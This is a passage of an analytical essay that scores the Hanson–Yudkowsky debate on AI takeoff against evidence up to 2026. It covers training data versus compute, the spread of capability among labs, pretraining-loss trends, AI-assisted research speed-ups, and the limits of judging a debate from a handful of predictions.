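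Another commenter objected that newer models were matching older ones ten times their size, which is a gain from better methods. This objection has since become stronger. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far less, so recent gains have not come only from larger training runs.

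Human knowledge has been more important for language models than Yudkowsky's view of Go would suggest. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from different years, then trained the combinations at small scale. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and newer models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used 10^19 calculations, and the tests were relatively easy, so the balance may differ for leading models. The data also improved partly because people invented better ways to extract and filter text, so the result does not completely separate the effect of human knowledge from that of new ideas.

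1a3orn also mentioned that DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started, unlike AlphaGo Zero. StarCraft hides information and has far more possible actions than Go, so this is slight evidence that human examples matter more for tasks that more closely resemble real-world ones.

**The spread of ability** has mostly fit Hanson's view. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had leading general models. The gaps between these companies may be larger than they appear from their public models, because all three also have stronger unreleased models.

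Yudkowsky's forecast about how AI would **enter new domains** has held up better than Hanson's for tasks that people can describe in text. General models caught up with specialised systems in programming contests and mathematics, using one model where Hanson expected many tools. Specialised systems are still far ahead in chess, Go and weather forecasting. In 2023, one commenter credited Yudkowsky with predicting very general designs and the early arrival of powerful AI, and Hanson with predicting the importance of compute, large investments and companies that sell their work to the world. This still fits the evidence well.

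**Reliability** did not follow from general ability, although the inferred version of Yudkowsky's view suggests it would. It also remains lower in real work than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data from inside OpenAI and Google. Agents completed much shorter tasks in real work than forecast, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Messy work contains many cases that benchmarks leave out, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a mass of details.

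### The acceleration in 2026

Developers judge pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, by the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss on the company's own code for its models since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

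*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one year at the new rate.

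This surprised people who thought pretraining had run its course. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were all disappointed with their latest large training runs. That was a reasonable description of the time. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But it would have been a mistake to expect the slow period to continue.

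The slow period also makes the change look more abrupt than the underlying research may have been. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research. If so, many small advances accumulated steadily and reached the models all at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in compute, and automation by AI to a smaller extent. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year, which is between the two rates Cotra and colleagues found.

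Part of the acceleration may also come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text. That text is computer code, so training on more code could lower the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere.

Loss also leaves out the training that comes after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which include scores on an index that combines many capability tests:

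| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose a great deal while the loss stayed almost flat, and GPT-4.5 scored much lower than o3 despite having a better loss. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not mean a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do.

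Direct measures of capability give smaller figures. METR also studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of this speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, but one of its four measures showed none.

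The acceleration is better evidence against steady progress than for foom. Christiano's argument implied that abrupt changes should be rare in a large industry, but the pace changed sharply in one of the most heavily funded industries in the world. However, the improvement took months rather than Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", and OpenAI does not credit most of it to self-improvement. Microsoft reported a loss of 0.819 for its own model on the same test, so at the new rate OpenAI's model, at 0.76, was only about four and a half months ahead. Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, though, and other developers may be further behind.

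Gradual improvement in prediction can still produce sudden gains on particular tasks. If a proof needs 100 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. Accuracy on individual steps would seem to improve slowly while the share of finished proofs jumped. Something similar may explain why OpenAI's mathematical results arrived suddenly. Pachocki thinks there could be a similar burst of progress in pretraining research itself as soon as 2027, which would be much closer to what Yudkowsky described.

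### How much these cases can settle

Five clear predictions, split three to two, are too few to show whose general view was better. Five coin tosses would split three to two about 62% of the time. 1a3orn accordingly called Hanson's record only a little better and accepted that other weightings could produce a tie.

The predictions also overlap. Sharing became easier, improvements spread between projects and compute became decisive largely because the whole field adopted big neural networks. If each of these results was twice as likely on Hanson's view as on Yudkowsky's, three independent results would favour Hanson by eight to one, but three results of a single event would favour him by only about two to one.

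People also choose their examples after seeing the results. Go is famous because AI improved at it abruptly, while people rarely cite the many problems on which AI improved at an ordinary pace. People may also misremember what was said. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people have no special brain area for designing cars, as a hint that simple designs would work across many domains, but 1a3orn searched the text of the debate and could not find the remark. Collecting data on many projects, including unremarkable ones, as Hanson proposed, would be a better test than another famous case.
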